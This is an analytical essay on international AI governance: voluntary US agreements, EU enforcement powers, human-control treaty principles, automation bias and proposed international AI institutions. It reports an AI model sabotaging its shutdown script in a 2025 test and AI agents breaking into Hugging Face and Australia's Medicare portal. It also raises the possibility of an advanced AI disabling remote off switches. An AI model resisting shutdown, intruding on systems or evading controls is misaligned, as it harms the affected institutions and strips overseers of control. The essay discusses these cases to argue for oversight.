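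President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start, but nobody announced a way to enforce it. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the audit reports, and that the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, mentioned "consequences" for companies that break the agreement without saying what they would be. Public promises may still do some good. Employees can quote them to their managers, and a company that breaks one may find it harder to persuade Congress not to regulate it.

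This episode supports Bremmer and Suleyman better than the June order does. Trump said the models' complexity made them very hard for outsiders to examine, which is close to Bremmer and Suleyman's claim that only the companies understand what they have built. The companies may also end up writing the detailed rules. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body, which would decide, among other things, how to report incidents. He objects that OpenAI left its agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal off a list of incidents it published alongside its own reporting rules. Governments outside the United States had no part in the White House agreement, though its success or failure will affect them too.

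But the government chose to let the companies supervise themselves, because Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress could not agree on any. The June order shows that the government could demand more when it wanted to. Its lack of experts is a weakness that money and legal powers could reduce. Governments already employ examiners with the right to see banks' accounts, which are also too complicated for most outsiders.

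### Europe's untested powers

Unlike the White House, the European Union has set binding rules for the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. Its AI Act requires them to assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, testing models itself, and restricting models or withdrawing them from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

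These powers apply less clearly to a company's own tests, such as the one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission may have little power over a dangerous model until a company offers it to customers. The exemption would probably help a company less if it was already selling the same model in Europe.

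The Commission's strongest penalty, withdrawing a frontier model from the market, would also hurt Europeans, because hospitals and businesses would lose the model much as they lost Fable 5 in June. A company might threaten to leave Europe rather than hand over its secrets, and the threat would be more convincing if Europe had no good substitute. But Europe is a large and rich market, so a company that left would lose a lot of revenue to its rivals. Fines are easier to use because they leave the service running, though a very profitable company might pay them and keep breaking the rules.

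### Powers that states have not used

AI companies still decide what to build, how to test it and what to tell the public. They usually know first when something goes wrong, and they are likely to write many of the standards others use to judge them. These powers are substantial, but even the largest AI companies need electricity, buildings and staff in places where a government can send the police. Anthropic was seeking a valuation above $2 trillion in September 2026, according to Görgen, yet it had obeyed a letter from the Commerce Department within hours. The technopolar thesis is therefore mostly right about who has the knowledge and makes everyday decisions, but wrong about who prevails when a powerful state is determined to act.

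The United States could require companies by law to give audit reports to a public agency, disclose incidents by a deadline and let government experts test models before release. By the end of September it had imposed none of these requirements, relying instead on voluntary cooperation and an emergency order with doubtful legal backing. The European Union has written several of them into law but has not yet imposed a penalty for breaking them. China has more control over its companies, which is why Bremmer and Suleyman treat it as an exception to their thesis.

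Most other countries have fewer options. Kenya or Peru can fine a local user or block a service, but neither could make an American company open its laboratory, and the company would lose little by leaving a small market. Several such countries could jointly demand the same terms, as the members of the European Union do. Otherwise they depend on decisions made by the companies and by the American or Chinese government.

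## Human control as a treaty principle

Countries that can't give orders to an AI company can still press for a treaty, and many start by demanding that people stay in control of AI. In the full sense, human control is the practical power of accountable people to direct, correct and stop an AI system. Leaders who agree on little else, including those of the United States and China, endorse the idea. But the phrase covers several arrangements, some of which would hardly restrict a government or a company.

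### What the person in control does

Under the strictest form of human control, a person approves each act before it happens. For example, an officer confirms every target, or a caseworker signs every refusal of benefits. Under supervision, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Under the loosest form, people set the goals and limits, leave the system to work, and keep the power to shut it down.

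Human approval is hard to combine with AI agents because agents make so many decisions. If a large government's agents made a million decisions a day and a person spent two minutes reviewing each, the reviews would take about 33,300 hours a day, which would require about 4,170 people working eight-hour days. If the agents also worked at weekends and the reviewers didn't, the government would need about 5,830 reviewers. At $50,000 a year each, they would cost about $290 million a year, or 80 cents a decision. That is a low price for reviewing a ruling on someone's disability pension but far too high for reviewing how an email was sorted, so a treaty that required approval would have to specify which decisions it covered.

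Supervisors could instead check one decision in a hundred, which would take about 42 people. If a faulty update made 5% of decisions wrong, they would see about 500 of the 50,000 errors on the first day and could halt the system before the total reached 350,000 in a week. A rare fault that harmed ten people a day would be harder to catch, because it would turn up in their sample about once every ten days and they might well take it for a one-off. Supervision also works much better for payments, which an office can reverse, than for missiles.

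An off switch needs the fewest staff, but people may be reluctant to use it. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June showed that a company can shut down a model on its own servers if it accepts the disruption. Nobody can do the same for a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A model might also interfere with the switch. In 2025 the research group Palisade told OpenAI's o3 to allow itself to be shut down, but the model sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs. o3 is now old, but the test shows why a treaty would have to require proof that the switch works.

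### What leaders and companies have endorsed

Comparing AI with weapons, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, argued in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. On 21 September 2026 he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal. The official text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), says that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and that its use must follow international law.

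The Call asks companies for safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, although only a government can make testing mandatory. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks members of the United Nations to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". None of these requests mentions a person who approves, supervises or switches off a system, so control in this sense is closer to public control of an industry than to an operator's control of a machine.

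Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, on behalf of 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. The first signatories were an unusually broad group that included Germany, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China, where companies build nearly all the leading models, were not among them.

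France joined a follow-up in November, when six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a declaration in Paris that cites the Call. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. They also promised to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. These promises are more specific than the Call's, but fewer governments made them.

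The American and Chinese presidents discussed human control of military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. They had agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the result to a television interviewer the next day, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him at length. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which sounds like approval of each act. He then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would allow a general to start an operation and let drones choose every target.

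The Chinese account was different again. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but does not mention weapons or military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower and clearer understanding in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported it.

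Diplomats in Geneva have struggled for years to agree on how to describe human control over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. Many governments and campaigners want "meaningful human control". American military policy instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and American officials have argued that this need not mean manual control of the weapon. In 2022 China proposed banning only weapons that met several criteria at once, including that nobody could stop them once they had started, so a weapon with an off switch would escape the ban. A 2025 draft from the chair of the talks combined the American and campaigners' terms as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group works by consensus, so any one state can block a stricter text.

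AI companies helped to write the latest set of principles. According to *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026), King Charles met AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, which runs discussions on international affairs, then developed a text with participants in confidential talks. Contributors included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. The foundation published the principles on 4 December.

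Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all ten Dumfries House Principles. They describe AI as an engine of human progress and treat prudence at the frontier as common sense. AI must serve people and the environment, those with power over it should answer for how they use it, and humans must stay accountable "where stakes are ultimate". The principles cover what AI does in the physical world as well as on computers. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and people should share its benefits and burdens fairly. The last two concern fulfilling work and access to education.

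Accountability is weaker than control, because a minister can be accountable for a decision they never saw and could not have stopped. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) similarly describes humans as keeping "responsibility" for the most consequential decisions. In the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, asked for more, including clarity about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life and people equipped to intervene when something goes wrong.

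The most practical idea in the principles is a right of appeal. If AI plays a part in a decision with very serious consequences, for example in health care, schools, the courts or security, the person affected should be able to take the case to a human. This needs far fewer staff than universal approval. If 1% of the million daily decisions led to an appeal and each took half an hour, 625 officials could hear them all, spending fifteen times as long on each case as they would under universal approval. But an appeal helps only people who know that something went wrong. Many Australians did not challenge the Robodebt scheme's calculations and paid debts they did not owe.

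None of these statements is legally binding. The Ditchley Foundation says its principles are not meant "to prescribe a regulatory system", and nobody checks whether companies follow them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that recent cyberattacks show companies can't keep acting as though they alone decide what happens.

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty. It needs five ratifications to come into force, at least three of them from members of the Council, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. The United States, Britain and the European Union all signed it that year. Parties must have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" for AI that affects human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and must give people ways to challenge its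 use. However, each state can decide how to deal with private companies. The convention also excludes national defence and lets states exempt their national security work, so it applies more readily to public agencies such as benefits offices than to armies or AI laboratories.

### Why states might want the rule

A person who must answer for a decision has a reason to check it. Without such a person, an official can blame the software, the supplier can blame the official's instructions, and the victim may have nobody to sue. A treaty could require states to name who is responsible before they deploy an AI system. This matters most for victims of another country's AI, who have few other ways to get an answer.

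Human control also lets people correct mistakes. An AI system may have faults that testing missed, including slightly wrong goals, but people can repair them later as long as they can stop or change the system. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 appeal for international limits on AI, says many experts warn that meaningful human control will become increasingly difficult to exert. If they are right, states have good reason to agree to require human control before they depend on systems that nobody can easily switch off.

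Requiring a person to approve an attack adds a delay, which in a crisis can prevent a war that neither side wants. The usual example is Stanislav Petrov, who doubted the Soviet warning system in 1983. But people also misread machines. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but the crew believed it was diving towards them. Petrov's example still counts in favour of human approval, because a mistaken captain hits one target, while the same fault in a widely used automated system could cause the same mistake everywhere the system is used at once.

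A promise of human approval would also change how a rival interprets an accident. If both sides have declared that a person approves every strike, an attack caused by a drone's software fault looks deliberate. The government that owns the drone would have to admit either to an act of war or to breaking its promise. That gives states a strong incentive to prevent such faults, but it could make the first hours after an accidental attack more dangerous.

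The principle's broad support is another argument for it. Treaties usually start from something that most governments already accept, and the governments that accept human control include the United States and China, rivals that disagree about chips, trade and Taiwan. Some of the agreement would disappear once negotiators had to choose between approval, supervision and an off switch. Still, the nuclear pledge shows that the two countries can agree on a specific version when it requires little of them.

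### Approval that becomes a formality

Requiring human approval doesn't guarantee that the person approving will exercise judgment. Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to follow a machine's advice even when they have good evidence that it is wrong. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though they could see from reliable gauges that it was wrong.

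Experts also defer to AI systems. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%. They saw the same images they would have judged without help, so the drop came from their reluctance to disagree with the suggestion.

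These figures suggest that approval could be a poor safeguard for the million decisions a day. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each case handles 240 a day. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, about five of those decisions are errors. A reviewer who did as well as the inexperienced radiologists would catch one of these errors, and a reviewer who did as well as the most experienced would catch about two. The radiologists also got about a fifth of the images wrong when the suggestion was right. If reviewers overruled correct decisions anywhere near that often, they would add far more mistakes than they removed.

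The numbers in a benefits office would differ, because medical images are hard to classify and the researchers deliberately made many of the suggestions wrong. The effect also varies a great deal between settings. A review by Kate Goddard and colleagues (2012) pooled studies of computer advice in health care and found that wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. That is a much smaller effect than the mammogram study suggests, but it would still matter at a million decisions a day. More accurate AI might make people less watchful, because a reviewer who has approved a thousand correct decisions in a row expects the next one to be correct.

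Training and incentives can help. In a later experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer of these errors when they knew they would have to account for their accuracy. This is some of the best evidence for the accountability in the Dumfries House Principles, provided that someone actually holds people to account. Pairs working together in the simulated cockpit, however, made about as many automation errors as people working alone. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course might therefore be worse than no training if it leads people to rely on AI too much.

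### Rivals who drop the rule

Waiting for a person to decide whether to fire can lose a battle. A missile that comes over the horizon 25 kilometres from a ship reaches it in about 80 seconds at just under the speed of sound, but in only 15 seconds at five times the speed of sound. Navies already accept automated defence against such missiles. The American Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect, track and fire on an incoming missile by itself after a sailor has switched on its automatic mode. Few people regard this as a loss of human control, because a person decides when to turn it on, the gun fires at a narrow class of targets, and the crew can turn it off.

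The same arrangement can fail with a less predictable system. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The soldiers had about a minute to decide. An American review later found that operators had learned to trust the software. They were formally in control, but they did not have time to question it and were not in the habit of doing so.

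A government that keeps decisions under human control also has to worry about rivals that don't. Bessent said the understanding with China had nothing to do with competition, but that is true only while each side expects the other to respect the understanding. Satellites that can photograph missile silos can't show whether an officer or a program approves a drone's targets. Often the only difference is a software setting, which an army could change within minutes of a war starting. A state might therefore keep its promise in peacetime while preparing to break it in a war.

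This objection is weakest for nuclear weapons. A state with missiles on submarines can still retaliate hours or days after an attack, so it gains little from letting a machine launch them faster. Strict human approval is easiest to justify for these weapons because a mistake would be worst and delay would matter least. For close defence against missiles and drones, human supervision within fixed limits of time, place and target is probably the most that states would accept. Attacks on people fall between these two cases. Requiring approval would slow an army down, but a mistaken attack may kill a civilian.

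### Control by whom?

A dictator with an obedient robot army would satisfy the plain wording of most of these declarations, because a human would control the army. Davidson and colleagues want military AI to refuse orders to help with a coup, whoever gives them. This safeguard limits the control of the person giving the order so that the law can prevail. A treaty that required AI systems to obey their operators in everything would forbid this safeguard and make it easier for a small group to seize power.

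The declarations treat this problem unevenly. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) says the Finnish and Norwegian appeal aims to keep the most advanced models under the control of humankind, which no single ruler or company could claim to represent. The Dumfries House text says that power should not be unaccountable, but does not say to whom its holders should answer. Xi leads a one-party state, and his call for human control is compatible with control by that party alone.

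A treaty could require that no single person be able to change a military system's orders or disable its limits, much as nuclear forces commonly require two people for a launch. This would avoid prescribing how each country should govern itself, which negotiators can't settle and China would refuse to accept in a treaty. Rulers may accept the requirement because it would also protect them from an ambitious general. It would do little against a whole leadership that acted together.

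### Wording an outsider could check

A treaty that requires "meaningful" or "appropriate" human control leaves each government to judge its own compliance. A testable rule specifies an act, the person who must perform or approve it, and a record that someone else can inspect. According to CoinGeek, the red lines campaign endorses no particular limits but gives examples, including a ban on delegating nuclear launch authority to AI. An inspector would at least know what to look for under that ban. Another example, a ban on lethal weapons without meaningful human control, would return negotiators to the argument in Geneva.

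European law already contains more exact language. Since 2018, people in the European Union have had the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions "based solely on automated processing". An organisation could try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve each decision without reviewing it. In a 2023 case about Schufa, a German agency that calculates credit scores for banks, the EU's highest court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it, even though the bank makes the final choice about the loan. A treaty could likewise define human control by whether a person had any real influence on the decision.

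The EU's AI Act goes further for systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for police and border work. Separate verification is important because working in pairs helped so little in the cockpit experiment. An auditor can check whether each person recorded a judgement before seeing the other's.

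Records of approval still don't show whether anyone was paying attention, but inspectors could test this by planting errors in the cases officials review. Airports test screeners in a similar way, by inserting pictures of guns and knives into X-ray images of real luggage. A treaty might provide that no state may use AI to cut a person's benefits unless a named official, with the authority to change the result, reviews the case and records a reason. It might also require officials to catch at least 80% of the planted errors. An office that caught 90 of 200 would score 45%, give or take about seven points, and would clearly fail. Officials might learn to recognise the planted cases, so inspectors would have to model the planted errors on real ones and keep changing them.

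Inspectors could also use drills to test supervision and shutdown. An inspector could order a stop without warning, time how long it took, and check that no copy of the system was still running. The test should include a day of work without the AI, because a hospital or ministry that can't function without a system will hesitate to switch it off. For frontier models, the Call asks that qualified evaluators have "sufficient access". A treaty could make this testable by listing what evaluators could see and how many weeks before release they could see it.

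Armies won't let foreign inspectors watch their operations, so military rules need a weaker check. Each side could log who authorised every attack and regularly give the other a digital fingerprint of the log. This short code reveals nothing about the entries, but it would no longer match if anyone altered them. After a disputed strike, the accused state could show the relevant entries and prove that it had not rewritten them. It could still have entered a false name at the time, or claimed that an officer had approved a strike the officer never saw. Investigators would therefore have to compare the log with radar tracks and radio messages, and a state that expected this would have a reason to keep its officers in the decision.

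## Treaty principles that protect states' ability to govern

A government can keep people in charge of its own AI and still lose the ability to govern. Foreign hackers might use AI agents to wipe its tax records, or a supplier might suddenly withdraw the AI model its benefits office relies on. A treaty could include a governability principle that prohibits anyone from building or using AI in ways that leave public authorities, at home or abroad, unable to perform their functions.

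The best-known proposals for AI treaties don't use the word "governability" in this way, so the principle is a reconstruction from several texts. The closest is Article 5 of the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which requires states to try to prevent anyone from using AI to undermine "the integrity, independence and effectiveness of democratic institutions and processes". Effectiveness comes close to governability, though the article covers only democratic institutions. Other parts of the principle come from older law. According to *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security article by the non-profit Partnership on AI, international law protects AI agents that carry out "inherently governmental functions", including health care and social services. It also arguably obliges states to take care that AI agents developed on their territory do not harm other countries.

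A principle protecting states' ability to govern needs a threshold, because almost any new technology makes some part of government harder. Encrypted messages hamper detectives, for example, but the police still function. A treaty might list functions, such as counting votes, collecting taxes and running courts, and apply only when AI stops an authority from performing one of them. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal would not have breached the principle under this test, because Medicare kept working. Slow damage, such as a flood of AI-written filings that overwhelms a regulator, would be harder to address, because it could happen without any single firm doing anything unusual.

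### A duty to regulate companies

Treaties ordinarily bind only states, so a treaty on governability could require each state to regulate the companies under its jurisdiction. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) treats technology leaders' warnings as a reason for urgent international legal efforts. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a legal duty to act.

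Druzin and colleagues base their argument on the right to life. Human rights law requires states to protect people from threats to life, whoever or whatever causes them, although it doesn't bind AI companies directly. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to a natural disaster, and the Inter-American Court has said that a state can be responsible for serious harm abroad from activities on its territory. Druzin and colleagues add the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse a state from acting against serious and irreversible harm. They conclude that, because many experts think AI might cause human extinction, states must regulate its development even though nobody knows how likely extinction is. For other dangerous activities, the European Court has required rules on licensing, operation, security and supervision.

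Some of the decisions that Druzin and colleagues rely on support a narrower duty. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people, and the European Court of Human Rights found Turkey at fault partly because an expert report had warned of the danger two years earlier. They also cite a 2022 case in which the UN Human Rights Committee considered what rising seas might do to Torres Strait islanders within 10 to 15 years. The committee did not find that Australia had violated the islanders' right to life, because Australia still had time to protect them.

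The duty is also hard to enforce in the countries where most frontier AI companies are based. China has signed but never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the United States has long denied that the covenant covers people outside its territory. Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life binds all states as customary law. They may well be right, but no court could make either country comply. A company can also ruin a tax system without endangering anyone's life, so a treaty would have to create most of the duty to protect governability.

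Critics of early regulation, such as the legal scholar John McGinnis, argue that AI's benefits are certain while experts disagree about existential risk, so governments should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues point out that Cass Sunstein, an influential critic of the precautionary principle, accepts it for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This is a fair answer to the critics about extinction, but it is less helpful for harms such as an overwhelmed licensing office, which a government can measure and repair. Rules to prevent harms of that kind should have benefits that outweigh their burdens.

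Even a modest reporting duty could help in ordinary cases. If a treaty had required the United States to make its AI companies report any break-in at a foreign public body within 72 hours of detecting it, Australian officials would have heard of the Medicare breach at least 26 days sooner. The rule would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach.

A stronger duty would cover the release of models. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to have outsiders test powerful models and to let governments block or reverse their release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A treaty on governability would need to add tests for damage to public institutions, which can happen without a cyberattack.

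The forum post *Defeatism on AI regulation is counter productive* lists the European Union, China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore among the governments that have passed AI laws in the past three years. But a law can formally satisfy a treaty and change little. Japan's 2025 act, for example, sets no penalties for companies.

Some states may not supervise their AI developers, a problem shipping has had for decades. The law of the sea requires each state to control the ships that fly its flag, but many owners register their ships in countries with lax inspectors. In 1982 European countries began a joint scheme to inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain unsafe ones. Countries that buy AI could likewise refuse models from any country that doesn't supervise its developers.

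### A ban on interfering with other states' institutions

International law already forbids states from coercing one another on matters each has the right to decide for itself, such as who governs it. Just Security gives AI agents that interfere in foreign elections as an example. Lawyers have also worked out some of the details of how the law applies to cyberattacks. Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* describes the Oxford Process, a group that Koh and other lawyers formed during the COVID-19 pandemic. More than 100 specialists signed each of the group's statements, which cover cyber operations, including those against health care, elections and infrastructure.

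A new treaty would be most useful where coercion is hard to define. Changing the vote totals in another country's election computers is clearly coercive, but a million AI agents arguing with its voters online are only trying to persuade them, as the BBC World Service does. A ban on particular methods, such as posing as another country's citizens or tampering with its records, would be easier to apply than a ban on influence.

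The existing rule against intervention probably doesn't cover the sudden loss of a model that public services depend on. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had illegally intervened in Nicaragua by supporting armed rebels, but not by imposing a trade embargo. By the same reasoning, a government could probably cut off a foreign hospital's AI without breaking this rule. A treaty could require 90 days' notice before a government orders a company to withdraw a model from another country's essential services, except in an emergency. The strength of this protection would depend on how broadly the exception applied, and the American government would surely have invoked it for its June order to Anthropic.

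Victims would also struggle to prove who was responsible. Just Security notes that an AI agent's acts don't automatically count as those of a state, and that states usually answer only for harm they could foresee. A government could therefore leave an attack to a private group and blame the harm on unpredictable software. The duty to regulate would partly solve this problem, because the victim would have to show only that the government had failed to supervise the group.

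States have a poor record of keeping similar promises. In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including Russia, agreed that states should not knowingly damage one another's critical infrastructure. That December, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The 2015 norms were voluntary, but Russia has broken binding treaties too.

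States could build some treaty compliance into their AI agents. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that carry out instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. This would help a government that wanted to comply but feared that its AI agents or an overzealous official would break the rules. It would do less to reassure a rival, which could test the agent it was shown but could not know whether the government's spies used a different one.

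### Benefits and expertise for countries without frontier AI

Rules against harm do little to help a government that can't examine the AI its citizens use. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) argues that debates about AI lack a serious discussion of "who gains, who loses, and who decides". The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian research institute CIGI, treats distributing AI's benefits worldwide as a goal alongside reducing risk. A treaty could offer access to models, computing power, money or training to countries without frontier AI.

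Expertise is much cheaper to share than wealth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI companies sell services worth $500 billion a year and a treaty takes 0.5% of that, or $2.5 billion. If 130 countries divided the money equally, each would get about $19 million, enough to pay 190 examiners $100,000 a year. Hiring them would do far more for governability than dividing the same money among the countries' 5 billion people, who would get 50 cents each.

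Leading countries could also gain from sharing AI's benefits. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), countries outside a project to build AGI should receive major benefits because they might otherwise steal its models, attack it, or take shortcuts on safety to catch up. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, suggest making benefits conditional on keeping the treaty's rules. The nuclear non-proliferation regime similarly offers civilian nuclear technology to states that forgo nuclear weapons.

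The nuclear example also shows that recipients can repurpose shared technology. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear test. An AI model is far easier to repurpose than a reactor, so a treaty might offer supervised access to models instead of copies. Giving states cash instead could make rulers less dependent on their taxpayers, much as oil income can.

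Countries with valuable technology often resist sharing it. The 1982 law of the sea convention would have required deep-seabed mining companies to transfer technology to developing countries on fair terms. The United States refused to sign, and in 1994 negotiators dropped the requirement to win over industrial countries. But countries without frontier AI can build some of this capacity themselves. *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* (Purvis and Razzouk, 2026) urges governments to form cross-border AI partnerships as the industry consolidates. Such a partnership could train examiners for all its members.

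### One convention with later protocols

A framework convention could contain all these duties and set up a secretariat and regular meetings to negotiate the later protocols. Villalobos and Maas favour one partly because they fear that the United States and its allies might otherwise agree on safety rules that protect their lead, while China gathers developing countries around a rival treaty with strong promises to share benefits. A single convention could include general commitments on both safety and benefit-sharing.

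It would also suit a technology that is still changing fast. Rules written too early may miss the real problem, while rules written late have to overcome the habits and interests that have formed around the technology. Multilateral treaties are hard to amend, so a detailed early treaty could preserve its mistakes for decades.

The main drawback of framework conventions is the wait for protocols. The Kyoto Protocol came into force eleven years after the climate convention, and the Paris Agreement took 22. The biodiversity convention's protocols on modified organisms and genetic resources took ten and 21 years. The Montreal Protocol came into force only four months after the ozone convention. It helped that a few companies made most of the harmful chemicals and could develop substitutes to sell. A few companies also make most frontier AI, but they have no obvious substitute for it.

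Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid treaty with firm duties where states already agree, a list of protocols that states must negotiate (perhaps by set dates), and some way to check compliance from the start. A duty to report break-ins at foreign public bodies could be firm immediately, while a fund for examiners would probably need a protocol. Deadlines make it harder for governments to let the talks lapse quietly, though they can't force agreement.

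The Paris Agreement would be a looser model. Under it, countries set their own climate targets and update them every five years. Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* recommends a similar framework for AI that can evolve and is more flexible than a classic treaty. Such an agreement is easy to join, but governments could choose targets that suit their own companies.

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht disputes the common assumption behind such designs that some arrangement could in principle satisfy every country. If a leading state doesn't want to share its technology, better drafting won't persuade it to. His objection is weaker against reporting break-ins, which would require little of a leading state and would also protect its own agencies.

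### Who would restrain the protector?

Such a treaty needs an institution to run it. In July 2025, China became the first major power to formally propose an international AI institution, according to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal also calls on governments to explore creating one. An office that only collects reports would threaten nobody, but it couldn't stop a state or company whose AI was overrunning other countries' institutions. A body that could stop such a state or company would probably need control of the computing power or better AI of its own, and it might then override the governments that created it.

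Forethought considers an extreme version of this danger, in which AI begins to improve itself very quickly. The first project to build AGI might then soon have a superintelligence that could disarm other countries and stop them from catching up, which would effectively make the project's board a world government. Forethought thinks this possibility strengthens the case for a coalition of democratic governments to run the project, with fixed voting shares, a time limit and guarantees for outsiders, though it holds these conclusions only weakly.

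Fixed voting shares would stop a country from gaining power by multiplying its population, which might become possible after AGI, for example by giving citizenship to digital minds. Suppose two members start with 100 million citizens each, and one grows to 10 billion. If every citizen had a vote, that country would hold 99% of the votes. If each country's share were fixed at half, it would gain no power by growing, but each of its citizens would have a hundredth of the influence of a citizen in the other country. Forethought admits that fixed shares could become very disproportionate.

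Voting rules inside the coalition also don't protect people outside it. Forethought argues that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people matters much more than going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion, which is only about a tenfold increase. It also worries that wider membership would bring in support for authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. These are reasons to worry about a global vote, but they don't show that the excluded billions would be safe. Their governments could lose control of their countries to a body in which they had no say, and a principle of governability ought to prevent that.

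The time limit is modeled on Intelsat, which governments set up in 1964 under an interim agreement to run communications satellites. The United States began with 61% of the votes, and a permanent agreement later capped every member at 40%. But the United States needed other countries to build ground stations and send calls through the satellites. A coalition with superintelligence might need nothing from anyone else by the time its term ran out, so an expiry date does not solve the commitment problem.

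Guarantees of sovereignty can also be broken. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders when it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014. States outside the project would be safer if it depended on something they controlled, such as chipmaking equipment, though a superintelligence might soon learn to do without it.

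The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal that builds on deterrence by sabotage, would give states more direct control. An international organisation would gather most frontier computing power in a few closely monitored sites and develop AI there. Its leaders would serve fixed terms and could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as building defences. A large minority of member states, perhaps 30%, could switch off the computers remotely. In an extreme case, a single state could attack the sites with missiles, so the organisation would put them far from cities.

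The off switch is the best part of this plan because it would not need the organisation's consent, but its threshold is difficult to set. In an organisation with 20 equal members, any six could shut down AI that the others' hospitals relied on, or threaten to do so to win concessions. If votes were weighted, as Forethought suggests, the United States might hold 30% of them and could use the switch alone. A higher threshold would reduce both dangers but make it easier for a bloc to protect a reckless project. The organisation would also have the world's best AI, which might find a way to disable the switches. Missiles don't have that weakness, but they protect only the countries that have them.

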